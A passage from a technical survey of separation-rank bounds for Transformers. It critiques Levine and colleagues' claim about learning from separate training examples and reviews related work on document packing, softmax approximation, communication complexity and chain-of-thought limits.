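For the 12-layer network, F/n is at most about 10^−246. When the error ε is well above that, the bound is close to 1/ε², which is about a million at ε = 0.001 and 10^32 at double precision. The bound rises to about 10^492 as ε approaches zero, so it is also higher than the published bound at the published error.

At ordinary precision, though, this matrix can't give a much higher bound, because of a theorem of Alon and colleagues. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if it is a table of dot products between vectors. M has this property, since it is an entrywise power of such a table. Alon and colleagues prove that if the entries are also at most 1 in size,

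ε-rank(M) ≤ 9 ln n / (ε² − ε³)

A random projection maps the n vectors into a space with far fewer dimensions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, some projection changes each dot product by at most ε. The rank of the table of new dot products is at most the number of remaining dimensions. The random-sign construction for equality uses a similar idea.

For the 12-layer network, the two results leave this range:

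| Permitted error | Rank of M, at least | Rank of M, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 2.3 million |
| 0.001 | 998,001 | 2.1 × 10^10 |
| 10^−16 | 10^32 | 2.1 × 10^36 |
| 0 | 10^990 | 10^990 |

The upper limit depends on the network's size only through ln n. Doubling the depth to 24 layers raises the exact rank of M from about 10^990 to about 10^3,148, but raises the upper limit at a given error only by a factor of 3.2. The matrix behind the exact lower bound therefore can't show that depth has an enormous advantage at ordinary precision. The theorem of Alon and colleagues applies to this matrix but not to everything a network can compute, so other weights or inputs might show such an advantage.

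The network can also produce a small Hadamard matrix, which gives a better bound when the permitted error is large. The weights stay the same, but the token in group A now holds a row of the 256-by-256 Hadamard matrix, and the token in group B holds a list with a single 1 and 255 zeros. Their dot product is an entry of the Hadamard matrix. Each further layer raises it to an odd power, which leaves +1 and −1 unchanged. At an error of 0.1, the approximate separation rank is therefore at least 254 at every depth of two or more layers, compared with 81 from the matrix M. This bound grows with the width, since a wider network has room for a larger Hadamard matrix, but it doesn't grow with depth.

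## Text seen together in one context versus text seen in separate training examples

Developers split a training corpus into examples short enough for the model to process at once. Attention can directly connect two related passages in the same example. If the passages are in different examples, the first can affect how the model processes the second only by changing the weights. In *The Inductive Bias of In-Context Learning*, Levine and colleagues used separation rank to compare the two cases. They concluded that at common learning rates, seeing the passages separately reduces the model's ability to combine them as much as removing about six layers would. Their proof doesn't support that figure, but later experiments show that seeing two facts together often makes a difference.

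### Marking which sentence each vector came from

Take two sentences, S_1 and S_2, with N tokens each. The in-context representation is the network's output when both sentences share one input of 2N tokens. For the sequential representation, the network first takes one training step on S_1, which changes every weight θ to

θ − η · ∂ℒ(S_1)/∂θ

where ℒ(S_1) is the loss on S_1 and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The updated network then processes S_2 alone, and its output is the sequential representation.

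The 2020 definition of separation rank treats the token vectors as the inputs. This doesn't work in the sequential case because token vectors are weights, so after the training step, the vectors of S_2 depend on S_1. Levine and colleagues therefore add two vectors, a and b, each with d_x entries. Whenever the computation uses a token vector for S_1, they multiply it by a, entry by entry, and whenever it uses one for S_2, they multiply it by b. If a and b contain only 1s, the output doesn't change. With the two sentences held fixed, the output is a function of a and b. The sequential separation rank is the separation rank of this function, with a as one group of inputs and b as the other.

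For the in-context representation, this measure has a short upper bound. Every term of the output contains 3^L = 2C + 1 factors from a and b together, so one of the two vectors supplies at most C of them. If we group the terms by the powers of whichever vector supplies fewer, we get

sep ≤ 2 · binom(d_x + C, C)

In the running example of width 10, this is about 2.1 × 10^10 at depth 4. For deep networks, the logarithm grows at most in proportion to L · d_x, the rate in the paper's Corollary 1. Levine and colleagues take that rate from their 2020 theorem, whose proof has the gap described earlier. Counting the powers of a and b directly avoids the gap.

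The sequential representation has an even shorter bound. Every input vector now belongs to S_2 and contains b once, so every term has exactly 3^L factors from b, however the training step changed the weights. The output is therefore a sum of monomials of degree 3^L in b, each multiplied by some function of a, and

sep ≤ binom(d_x + 3^L − 1, 3^L)

This holds at any learning rate and for sentences of any length.

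At width 1, the two representations differ sharply. In a three-layer network where every weight and token vector starts at 1, the in-context output at a position in S_2 is b · (Na² + Nb²)^13, which has rank 14. The sequential output is b^27 times a function of a, so its rank is 1. This difference does not depend on the size of the learning rate. In wide networks, the two upper bounds are close.

The effect of one sentence can depend on the other even when the sequential separation rank is 1. Take a one-layer network of width 1, and let S_2 be a single token, either u or v. The output is the cube of that token's number, times a factor from the other weights. Suppose that training on one version of S_1 lowers the number for u from 1 to 0.9 and leaves v at 1, while training on another version does the reverse. The table of outputs has a row for each version of S_1 and a column for each token.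 Apart from a common factor in each row, the rows are (0.729, 1) and (1, 0.729). The table therefore has rank 2, and the effect of S_1 depends on which token follows. The sequential separation rank is still 1 for every pair of sentences, because it is computed by varying a and b while holding the words fixed.

One could avoid this by computing the ordinary separation rank of the output as a function of the two sentences, since each is a list of vocabulary items. Levine and colleagues don't do this, and their proof that their measure grows at the same rate as the ordinary one covers only the in-context case.

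### How the learning rate enters the bound

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their main result for networks deeper than log_3(d_x) is

in context: log sep grows like L · d_x

across examples: log ε-sep ≤ (L − ½ log_3(1/η)) · d_x

The in-context rate is an upper bound for all weights. Some weights approximately reach it, but only if the permitted error is as tiny as in the previous section's theorem.

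The proof for the sequential case starts from the updated token vectors. Each vector in S_2 is now the old vector plus η times a change that depends on S_1. The output multiplies 3^L entries of such vectors. When we multiply everything out, a term that takes the change k times, and the old vector the other times, carries a factor of η^k. There are binom(3^L, k) ways to choose the k places, so the total weight of these terms is roughly

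η^k · binom(3^L, k)

This is largest when k is about η · 3^L. At depth 12 with η = 10^−4, that is 53 of the 531,441 factors. Terms in which S_1 appears thousands of times contain such high powers of η that they hardly affect the output. Dropping them and counting the remaining terms gives a bound on the approximate separation rank.

The factor of one half comes from the spread of the remaining terms. The number of times that S_1 enters through a given coordinate has a range on the order of √(η · 3^L), ignoring factors that depend on the width. For the old vectors, the range is on the order of √(3^L). Multiplying the two ranges gives √η · 3^L possibilities per coordinate. For d_x coordinates, the base-3 logarithm of the total number of possibilities is then (L − ½ log_3(1/η)) · d_x.

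Levine and colleagues interpret the subtracted term as the number of missing layers, which is 4.2 at a learning rate of 10^−4 and 6.3 at 10^−6. Dividing the learning rate by nine should increase this number by one.

### Why the bound doesn't establish missing layers

The full theorem in the appendix requires 3^L to be greater than 2(1 + η) · d_x/η. The main text omits this condition, but without it the bound for a six-layer network of width 500 at η = 10^−6 would be negative. The condition also means that L is greater than log_3(1/η), so the subtracted term is less than half of L, and the reduced bound is still more than ½L · d_x in every network the theorem covers.

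A bound that hides constant factors can't distinguish L from ½L. The count of monomials in b already shows that the logarithm is at most of order L · d_x, so the theorem as stated is true but would also be true without the learning rate. To show a deficit of four or six layers, the proof would have to control the constant in front of L.

The last inequality in the proof contains 3^L to the power of about 4d_x, whereas a plain count that drops no terms contains 3^L to the power of only 2d_x. The next table compares the bounds for a network of width 1,024 with 24 layers, a learning rate of 10^−4 and sentences of 31 tokens.

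| Bound | Base-3 logarithm |
|---|---|
| In context, counting powers of a or b | 18,400 |
| Sequential, counting powers of b | 19,000 |
| Sequential, plain count of the proof's terms | 38,100 |
| Sequential, last inequality of the proof | 81,400 |

Dropping terms was supposed to lower the count, but the published bound is more than twice as large on this scale. The bound in the last inequality exceeds the plain count whenever the theorem's conditions hold. The small learning rate reduces this bound by about 4,300, but each additional layer raises it by about 4 · 1,024. Even if we accept the inequality, the reduction therefore offsets about one layer instead of 4.2.

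The error is in the step that drops terms. The proof works only if the total size of the dropped terms is at most a tiny fraction, δ, of the total size of the kept ones. It bounds this ratio by the number of dropped terms divided by the number of kept terms. That bound is smaller than δ only if we keep nearly all of the terms, so the argument can't show that a small share of them is enough.

The published proof has an even stricter condition, which requires the number of kept combinations of powers to be at least 2^N/(1 + δ) times an upper limit on how many combinations exist. Since δ is below 1 in any case of interest, no selection can meet this condition. It seems achievable in the proof only because the lemma that counts the kept combinations includes some with negative powers. Levine and colleagues then lower the cutoff until this inflated count is large enough, which produces the exponent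 4d_x.

A simpler argument also suggests that something is wrong. The theorem covers every error ε above zero, and its last inequality hardly changes as ε shrinks, so the limiting argument we used for unbounded inputs would extend the bound to the exact rank. But a small learning rate makes terms small without making any of them zero, so we have no reason to expect it to lower the exact rank.

The intuition behind the theorem may still be right. Terms with high powers of η are small, and a proof that used their sizes as well as their number might establish a reduction in the approximate rank.

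### What the theorem assumes about training

Even with a correct proof, the conditions would exclude most practical cases. The main text requires N² to be less than d_x, which limits each sentence to 27 tokens at BERT-base's width of 768, though the appendix requires only that N be less than d_x. At that width, the condition on 3^L requires at least 16 layers for a learning rate of 10^−4 and at least 20 for 10^−6. BERT-base has 12 layers, so the result doesn't cover it at either rate.

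The magnitudes of all weights and gradients must also lie between two positive limits. Levine and colleagues compare the upper limit to gradient clipping and weight decay, which keep gradients and weights from growing too large, and the lower limit to finite precision. Partway through the proof, they make the stronger assumption that all weights are positive and that the training step increases every one. This prevents terms from cancelling, but real networks have both positive and negative weights.

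The single training step is another simplification. Levine and colleagues point out that related sentences rarely appear in consecutive steps, so their setup should favour the sequential representation. This argument is reasonable if the concern is forgetting, but a model may also see the same information many times in different documents. If 100 steps added up to a change 100 times as large, the claimed deficit at a learning rate of 10^−4 would fall from 4.2 layers to 2.1. The theorem also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas their experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient.

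The paper cautions that the sequential bound may not be tight, so the real disadvantage could be much larger than six layers. It also cites Roberts and colleagues, who found that a 48-layer T5 model answered questions from memory about as well as models with 12 to 24 layers that were given the relevant documents. The paper suggests that the deficit might therefore be a fraction of the depth, or that optimization and generalization might also contribute. The comparison shows that a larger model can make up for missing documents, but it doesn't isolate depth, since larger T5 models differ in other ways too. Nobody in this line of work has tested the formula directly by varying depth and learning rate together.

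### Adding nearest neighbours to training examples

Levine and colleagues recommend putting sentences in the same training example when a task requires connecting them. This recommendation doesn't depend on the exact number of layers. They tested it in two experiments.

The first experiment used RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in masked words, and seven sentence-similarity benchmarks from the SentEval collection. In ordinary task-adaptive pretraining, a model continues its original training on text from the task. Levine and colleagues also searched 100 million Wikipedia sentences for close neighbours of each task sentence by comparing their vector representations. They then trained the model on the same sentences in four arrangements. They paired each Wikipedia sentence with either the task sentence it neighboured or a random one, and put the two either in the same training example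 or in separate examples in the same batch.

| Wikipedia sentences | Separate examples, same batch | Same example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched at random | 58.4 | 60.0 |
| Matched to neighbours | 58.8 | 61.0 |

Averaged over the seven benchmarks, RoBERTa scored 53.5 without further training and 59.8 after ordinary task-adaptive pretraining. Placing neighbours in the same example raised the score 1.2 points above the ordinary method, while placing them in the same batch lowered it by 1.0.

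Most of the benefit from sharing an example did not depend on the sentences being related. Moving neighbours from separate examples into the same one raised the score by 2.2 points, but doing the same with randomly matched sentences raised it by 1.6, so only 0.6 is specific to related text. Levine and colleagues suggest that examples containing only Wikipedia text dilute the training on the task, which would explain the 1.6 without separation rank. They report no error bars, so it is unclear whether the 0.6 is more than noise. On STS15, one of the seven benchmarks, ordinary task-adaptive pretraining scored 4.4 points higher than the neighbour method.

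For the second experiment, they trained a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters on Wikipedia for 200,000 steps. They then trained it for another 20,000 steps, with half of each batch made up of examples that grouped similar sentences from across Wikipedia. The model then answered questions from the Natural Questions benchmark without access to documents. It got roughly 250 out of 20,000 right, while three models with ordinary training each got fewer than 50.

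The relative gain is large, but accuracy only rises from below 0.25% to about 1.25%. On three language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, the same model scored slightly above the best of the three ordinary models, but all the models scored close to chance on two of the tasks. The experiment lacks the first experiment's most useful control, a model trained on the same neighbouring sentences in separate examples, so the improvement could come from seeing related sentences together or from the different mix of training text.

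### Related documents in larger models

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Pretraining*, tested a similar idea at a much larger scale. They trained models with 0.3 to 7 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of web text, filling each 8,192-token context with related documents instead of the random ones used in standard training. To do this, they linked each document to its nearest neighbours, looked for a path that visited every document once and kept similar ones next to each other, and cut the path into contexts.

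The next table shows results for the standard order, for the method of Shi and colleagues, and for a simpler method that places each document with its nearest neighbours and so repeats popular documents. They associate the simpler method with Levine and colleagues, among others.

| Test | Standard | Neighbours, with repeats | Related order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification from 32 examples in context | 66.0 | 61.8 | 71.3 |
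| Reading comprehension | 37.6 | 36.0 | 43.2 |
| Natural Questions, with documents | 28.5 | 20.1 | 32.2 |
| Natural Questions, from memory | 17.0 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| TriviaQA, with documents | 48.1 | 43.2 | 51.6 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 49.3 | 40.2 | 48.0 |

Training on related documents made the models better at using text in their context, but did not help them answer from memory. Shi and colleagues think their model memorises less, presumably because it can often predict a document from neighbouring documents. The result counts against the hope that grouping related text will generally improve the knowledge stored in the weights, which Levine and colleagues meant to show with their Natural Questions test.

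Shi and colleagues did not exactly replicate the experiment by Levine and colleagues. They grouped whole documents throughout training, whereas Levine and colleagues grouped sentences in a short final phase and kept half of each batch unchanged. The simpler method's poor results could also come from its repeated documents. Removing near-duplicates mattered a great deal even for the main method, because a model can copy from near-duplicates in its context. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia of 7.3 with this step and 8.3 without it, compared with 8.2 for the standard order.

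Questions that need several documents give a more relevant test, because the theory concerns dependencies between texts. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, continued training existing models on the Wikipedia articles behind two such question sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They put between one and ten articles in each training sequence, choosing them from the list of articles that the benchmark attaches to a question. After further training on questions and answers, the models had to answer new questions without seeing the articles. Accuracy, in percent, depended on the number of articles per sequence:

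| Articles per sequence | Gemma 2 2B, HotpotQA | Llama 3.2 3B, HotpotQA | Llama 3.2 3B, 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| 2 | 63.7 | 64.9 | 76.4 |
| 6 | 62.9 | 67.5 | 79.2 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 62.6 | 77.3 |

The gains appeared only when the model could attend from one article to another and Prato and colleagues regrouped the articles at every pass through the data. Larger batches did not have the same effect as putting more articles in a sequence. This agrees with the RoBERTa experiment, in which putting texts in the same batch did not substitute for putting them in the same training example.

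However, the models that saw several articles together also trained on more text, which may explain part of the improvement. For Gemma on HotpotQA, the training loss converged after 1.6 million articles with one per sequence, 2.8 million with four and 5.5 million with eight, counting repeats. The models also wrote out the articles they remembered before answering, so the test doesn't measure what a network can combine in a single pass, which is what separation rank describes. Much of the gain came from more accurate recall of individual articles. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.2 3B got the content wrong for 31% of the articles it correctly chose when trained with one article per sequence, 14% with two and 44% with ten.

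### Combining facts from separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested more directly whether models can combine facts in a single pass. They invented 693 chains of facts, in which one person is married to a second, who was born in some city. They finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these facts and asked for the birthplace of the first person's spouse. For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They used the other 243 for testing.

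When the two facts appeared in separate documents, all four models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them by reasoning in writing. Without written reasoning, their answers were no better than chance. But Llama 3 8B answered some of these questions directly when both facts had appeared in the same training document. It also succeeded without finetuning when the prompt contained the facts mixed with ten unrelated chains.

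This seems to strongly support the qualitative claim of Levine and colleagues, but Balesni and colleagues point to a different mechanism. If both facts are in one document, the first person's name helps to predict the city during training, so the model can store a direct link between them and later answer the question without combining the two facts.

They also tested whether the model failed because it stored the facts in the wrong layers. A network can look up the spouse and then the birthplace in one pass only if it stores the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. They forced this order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. This should have helped if the facts' location had been the only obstacle, but the model still failed.

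Learning two facts from separate text doesn't always prevent a model from combining them, either. In another experiment, the first fact was invented and the second was real, such as who created a programming language. The models had learned the invented fact from separate text but still answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues can't explain why models sometimes succeed here but fail when both facts are invented. A general limit on connecting separate training examples would have to account for both results.

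### Information that is in the weights but hard to use

The cleanest way to compare context with weights is to give both the same information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a set of facts either in its context or through finetuning. One dataset described invented celebrities, some of whom were always named before they were described. The researchers tested whether the model could name these celebrities from their descriptions. It was almost always right with the whole dataset in context, but almost always wrong after finetuning, because it tended to answer with names that it had been trained to produce.

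The gap was smaller on other tasks. Lampinen and colleagues built a network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with nonsense. With finetuning alone, the model got some reversals right, perhaps because it could also infer the answer from related facts. Context still had an advantage on reversals and simple deductions, but almost none on categories for which the training text contained only one fact. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some tests with the facts in context than after finetuning.

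Their most informative result for the theory came from expanding the finetuning data. They had a language model read the training text in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, then added these to the data. On the celebrity reversals, finetuning on the expanded text was nearly as accurate as putting the original text in context, and on several other tests it was more accurate. The network could therefore produce the right answers from information in its weights, but the original finetuning hadn't put the information there in a usable form. A limit on what the network can express doesn't explain that failure, because its depth and width were the same in both cases.

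Lampinen and colleagues also found a case where separating related text helped. Documents in the expanded data often stated the same fact in several ways, and finetuning worked better when each sentence was its own training example. They suggest that if the context already makes a sentence easy to predict, the model has little left to learn from it, so it stores less in its weights. *Contrast Matters* (2026) similarly reports that training with similar examples in context was less effective at teaching the task to the weights than training with random or deliberately contrasting ones. Sharing a context can help a model connect two texts but weaken its memory of each, which also fits the slight loss Shi and colleagues found when models answered TriviaQA from memory.

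Models can also have trouble reaching facts they learned in pretraining. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes models that learned attributes of many subjects from sentences whose grammar indicated the type of attribute. The models did poorly when they had to infer that type from examples in context. Finetuning on examples about some of the subjects solved the problem for the others as well, by teaching the models a new way to reach facts they already had. *Latent learning* (2025) proposes complementing learning in weights, which may remain tied to the format of the original experience, with a memory of past experiences.

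A context window holds a limited amount of text, so putting text in context is not always better than finetuning on it. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) compares the two in terms of information instead of separation rank. Once the data exceeds the window, more data no longer improves learning in context. Finetuning can then do better if it gains more information than the text in the window could provide. But if the finetuned weights cannot store enough to match the gain from context, finetuning remains worse however much data it receives.

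Information can also be put into weights without gradient steps. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), current AI models edited a language model's weights by writing code. When given 16 example pairs for a task and allowed to add their prior knowledge of it, the editing models matched finetuning. When restricted to the 16 pairs, Gemini 4 Argon stayed within three points of finetuning, and GPT-6 Astra fell five to seven points below it. The size of a learning rate does not limit these edits, so the argument from powers of η would not apply to them.

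## How far the bounds apply to real Transformers

Deployed Transformers have a softmax, nonlinear feed-forward steps and some form of normalisation, all of which the simplified network lacks. A softmax or a ReLU usually makes the exact separation rank infinite, so the exact upper bounds no longer hold. Whether any bound applies to a real model depends on which components the proof covers, how large the proof allows attention scores to be, what numerical precision it assumes, how many layers it allows, and whether the model may write out intermediate steps.

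### Why the exact rank becomes infinite

A single ReLU can make the separation rank infinite. An example is ReLU(x − y), with x in group A and y in group B. For x = 1, 2, 3 and y = 0, 1, 2, its table of values has rows (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). This table is triangular with 1s on the diagonal, so its rank is 3. The same pattern gives rank n for n values of each variable. A sum of R products, each a function of x times a function of y, gives a table of rank at most R, so no finite sum of such products equals ReLU(x − y).

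Softmax has the same effect because it divides. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention*, write the output of a softmax head at a fixed output token as

(α(A) + β(B)) / (λ(A) + μ(B))

where λ and μ add up the exponentials of the scores in each group, and α and β add up the same exponentials multiplied by the values. (The output token's own contribution is a constant, which we can include in α and λ.) If only the output token has a nonzero value, the head computes a constant divided by λ(A) + μ(B). A table with entries 1/(s_i + t_j) is called a Cauchy matrix, and it has full rank whenever the s_i are all different and the t_j are all different.

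A finite vocabulary makes the rank finite, but the maximum exact rank still doesn't distinguish deep networks from shallow ones. With suitable positional vectors, every possible half-text gives a different sum of exponentials. The table then has rank V^(N/2), which is the maximum, so a single layer with one softmax head can reach it and adding layers can't increase it.

### The case for leaving out softmax and ReLU

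Levine and colleagues defend their simplification with experiments on networks that rearrange or remove these components. Their main evidence that ReLU is not important comes from *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers* (2019), which trained a language model with 16 attention steps followed by 16 feed-forward steps, instead of alternating them. This model reached a perplexity of 18.82 on the WikiText-103 test set. Five ordinary models with different random seeds averaged 18.63 ± 0.26, and the best earlier recurrent network had reached 29.2.

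This is good evidence that a model can finish mixing positions before its first feed-forward step. It doesn't show that ReLU is unnecessary, because the model still applied 16 feed-forward steps afterwards. It also isn't evidence about softmax, because the attention steps kept it. The exact separation rank of the rearranged model is still infinite.

To justify leaving out softmax, Levine and colleagues cite Richter and Wattenhofer, who removed the normalisation from a BERT variant and found that it did about as well on almost all of their synthetic tasks. Levine and colleagues also mention models that drop softmax to save computation. These results make the simplified network reasonable to study, but two architectures with similar accuracy on a few tasks may not be able to compute the same functions.

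Levine and colleagues also say that layer normalisation mainly helps with optimisation, but a later result on induction heads, described below, shows that layer normalisation can reduce the depth a network needs.

### Approximate bounds for small attention scores

An approximate upper bound can still hold with softmax because polynomials approximate exponentials and division well over a limited range. Suppose that the query is fixed and that all scores and values lie between −1 and 1. The softmax denominator, λ + μ, then lies between N/e and N·e. On that range, replacing the division with a suitable polynomial of degree 9 changes the head's output by at most 0.001. Expanding the result gives at most 20 products of one-sided functions, however long the text is, whereas the exact rank can be V^(N/2).

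The query usually depends on the text too, which makes the bound much larger. If the output position is in group A, the exponential of a score q · k can depend on both a query from A and a key from B. For scores between −1 and 1, we can replace the exponential with the degree-4 polynomial mentioned earlier. In BERT-base's heads, expanding this polynomial gives up to binom(68, 4) = 814,385 products for one pair of tokens. Using the polynomial in the numerator and denominator, then replacing the division as before, gives about 10^29 products for the whole head, with an error below 0.005. This bound doesn't depend on the context length either. It is low enough to show that such a head cannot output inner products modulo 2 for 100-bit strings, even to within 1/3.

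The bound quickly becomes useless as scores grow. For scores up to 10, the 32-term series from the earlier exp(xy) example gives up to about 10^25 products even for a single pair of tokens.

Researchers use the same idea, called the polynomial method, to speed up attention. For this purpose, Alman and Song defined an approximation of the n-by-n attention table of one text as a product of two thin n-by-r matrices, and *Towards Infinite-Long Prefix in Transformer* (2024) restates their definition. *RoPE Attention Can Be Trained in Almost Linear Time* (2024) proves that with rotary positional embeddings, r can grow more slowly than any fixed power of n if the entries of the queries and keys stay well below √(log n). *Poly-attention* (2026) extends the method to attention that scores more than two tokens together, and *Multi-Layer Transformers Gradient Can be Approximated in Almost Linear Time*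 (2024) applies it to networks with several layers.

These papers concern the table for one text, whereas separation rank covers all possible texts. But the polynomial method computes each row of one thin matrix from a single query and each row of the other from a single key, so it also bounds the approximate separation rank of the exponentiated score as a function of two tokens.

Because of the restriction on the scores, the polynomial method works for diffuse attention but not for the sharp attention that retrieves a particular word. With entries below √(log n), the scores stay below log n after division by the head dimension, but a head that picks out one token needs larger gaps between scores. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) bounds the difference between softmax and a hard choice of the highest-scoring token by 2n·e^(−β),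 where β is the gap between the highest score and the next. With 1,000 tokens, β must be about 14.5 for this bound to fall to 0.001.

Sharp attention can also raise the rank of the table for a single text. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) proves that for any r from 2 to n, some n-by-n table of scores with rank r has full rank after softmax. The proof multiplies the scores by a large constant until each token attends almost entirely to itself. According to the paper, softmax doesn't seem to raise the rank much in practice. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) bounds the error from making the scores low-rank by dropping their smaller singular values. If no position dominates the singular vectors, the attention weights change by at most a multiple of the sum of the dropped values, and this multiple shrinks as the text gets longer. *WildCat* (2026)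 similarly bounds the error in the output when a low-rank table replaces the exponentiated scores.

Bounding a deep network means combining these approximations across its layers. With the polynomials above, one softmax layer has degree 81 in its inputs, which the simplified network reaches only after four layers. A ReLU is harder to approximate because of its kink. The best polynomial of degree n has an error of about 0.14/n on inputs between −1 and 1, so an error of 0.001 requires a degree of about 140. For any fixed depth, combining the approximations still gives an approximate bound that does not depend on N, as long as the scores stay small and the network has no causal mask. But this bound is far above the published ones, and each layer can amplify the errors of the layers before it.

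### Counting bits instead of products

Communication complexity gives bounds for networks with softmax and ReLU intact. Suppose Alice knows group A, Bob knows group B, and they exchange bits until one of them can state f(A, B). If they never need more than c bits, their conversation can take at most 2^c courses. The inputs that lead to a particular conversation consist of a set of A settings combined with a set of B settings, and the answer is the same for all of them. So f is a sum of at most 2^c products, one for each conversation, and

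c ≥ log_2 (rank of the table of f)

Alice and Bob can compute a single softmax layer with little communication. By the formula above, Alice only has to send her part of the numerator and denominator for each head. With p bits per number, that takes about H(d_a + 1)p bits, plus a few extra bits to round the sums safely. Bob can then finish the computation himself, including a feed-forward step of any size.

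For one layer with BERT-base's shape and 16-bit numbers, the total is 12 · 65 · 16 = 12,480 bits, so the layer can't test whether two halves of a text are identical if each half contains noticeably more than that many bits of information. The corresponding bound on the rank is 2^12,480, or about 10^3,757, compared with a separation rank of at most 769 for a simplified layer of the same width.

*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) uses this kind of argument for several tasks. In one, each token lists q positions, and the layer must output the average of the data stored there. The bound comes from set disjointness, where Alice and Bob each hold q bits and want to know whether both have a 1 in the same place. The table for one bit has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), so its rank is 2. Each further bit doubles the rank, so Alice and Bob must exchange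 at least q bits.

In the reduction, Alice's bits determine which positions one token lists, and Bob's bits determine the data. For each place i, Bob's number is 1 if his bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The token points to Bob's number if Alice's bit is 1, and to a fixed −1 otherwise. The average is −1 if the sets are disjoint and at least −1 + 2/q if they aren't, so an approximate average is enough to tell the two cases apart. Alice only has to send the token's query, which takes d_a · p bits. A single head therefore needs d_a · p to be at least proportional to q. A head dimension proportional to q · log N, plus room for the data, is enough, so the bound is close to the best possible.

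Their other main task, Match3, takes a list of N whole numbers and asks, for each one, whether it and two others in the list add up to a multiple of M. They prove that one layer can't do this if

d_a · p · H ≤ c · N / log log N

for some constant c. The version with pairs instead of triples takes only one head of dimension 3. Triples also become easy when the text contains hints. For example, if the other two numbers are always next to each other, two layers with heads of dimension 3 are enough. Sanford and colleagues suspect that language mostly consists of such easier cases.

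The theorem places little limit on real models. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 heads of dimension 128 and a context of 2,048 tokens. At 16-bit precision, d_a · p · H is 196,608, so unless c is very large, the theorem doesn't rule out that even a single layer of GPT-3 could solve Match3 over its full context.

The argument also fails after the first layer, because every position's vector then depends on both groups. Alice and Bob would have to exchange information about all N positions, which can take more bits than sending the text itself. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that deeper Transformers can't solve Match3 efficiently either. The main advantage of the separation-rank bounds for the simplified network is that they hold at any depth.

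### Softmax with unlimited precision

Kozachinskiy and colleagues avoid the assumption about precision. They arrange the values of a yes-or-no function in a matrix, in the same way as a matricized grid tensor, and use the matrix's VC dimension instead of its rank. The VC dimension is the largest number of rows on which the columns show every possible pattern of yes and no. The "split-VC dimension" is the highest VC dimension over all partitions.

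In the formula for a softmax head, they treat α and λ as the input, and β and μ as adjustable parameters. A small network then computes its answer from few parameters with few arithmetic operations, and a known theorem limits the VC dimension of any such family of functions. So at least one of the head dimension, the number of heads and the size of the feed-forward step must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the split-VC dimension. They apply this bound to Match3, to composing two functions, and to composing two relations. They also design an attention mechanism that scores triples of tokens. With it, one layer of constant size can do all three tasks.

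The test for identical halves shows how much precision matters. Its table has rank V^(N/2) but a VC dimension of only 1, so the VC-dimension method gives no useful bound. With unlimited precision, one small layer can do the test by encoding each half as one very long number, subtracting the two, and checking whether the difference is zero. With p-bit numbers, the communication argument shows that a small layer can't do the test on long texts.

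Inner products modulo 2 are hard by both standards. For m-bit strings, the columns show all 2^m patterns on the m rows whose strings contain a single 1, so the VC dimension is m. The size of any one-layer softmax Transformer that computes them must therefore grow at least as fast as some power of m, even with unlimited precision. The theorem doesn't specify the exponent, so it can't rule out a particular model at a particular text length.

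### Chain of thought

All these bounds describe a single pass through the network, but language models can write out intermediate results and read them back. In *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) calculate exactly how many such steps a single layer with one head needs to compute a given function. Their result assumes hard attention, where the head attends only to the highest-scoring token.

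The number equals the function's Ehrenfeucht–Haussler rank, a measure from decision tree theory that is unrelated to separation rank. Someone could work out the function's value by guessing entries of the input ("Is the first letter a 1? Is it a 2?"). The rank is the number of yes answers that the best guessing strategy needs in the worst case, and wrong guesses don't count. One yes answer corresponds to one step of hard attention because the head returns whichever item in the input comes first in a fixed ranking.

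In one task that Barceló and colleagues study, a model starts at position 1, reads the number there, moves to that position, and repeats this t times. The model can make one move per step, and they prove that it needs all t steps once the text is long enough. Adding attention heads doesn't reduce the number of steps. Finding the position of the k-th 1 in a string likewise takes k steps.

The paper cites a weaker result for softmax by Peng and colleagues, which requires a number of steps proportional to √(N/(d_x · H · p)). With GPT-3's width (d_x), number of heads (H) and 16-bit numbers (p), the denominator is about 19 million, so the square root is below 1 for any context length N shorter than about 19 million tokens.

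Longer chains of thought remove most of the limits. As Barceló and colleagues recount, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a softmax Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time if it can write polynomially many steps. A bound on separation rank therefore can't show that a deployed model is unable to do a task, unless the model has to answer without a chain of thought.

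### Heads, induction and normalisation

Separation rank also doesn't reflect some properties that matter in real attention layers. A simplified layer of width 10 has a separation rank of 11 for almost all weights, whether it has one head of dimension 10 or two heads of dimension 5. But *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2025) proves that dividing the width among more heads can greatly reduce the range of functions a layer can represent.

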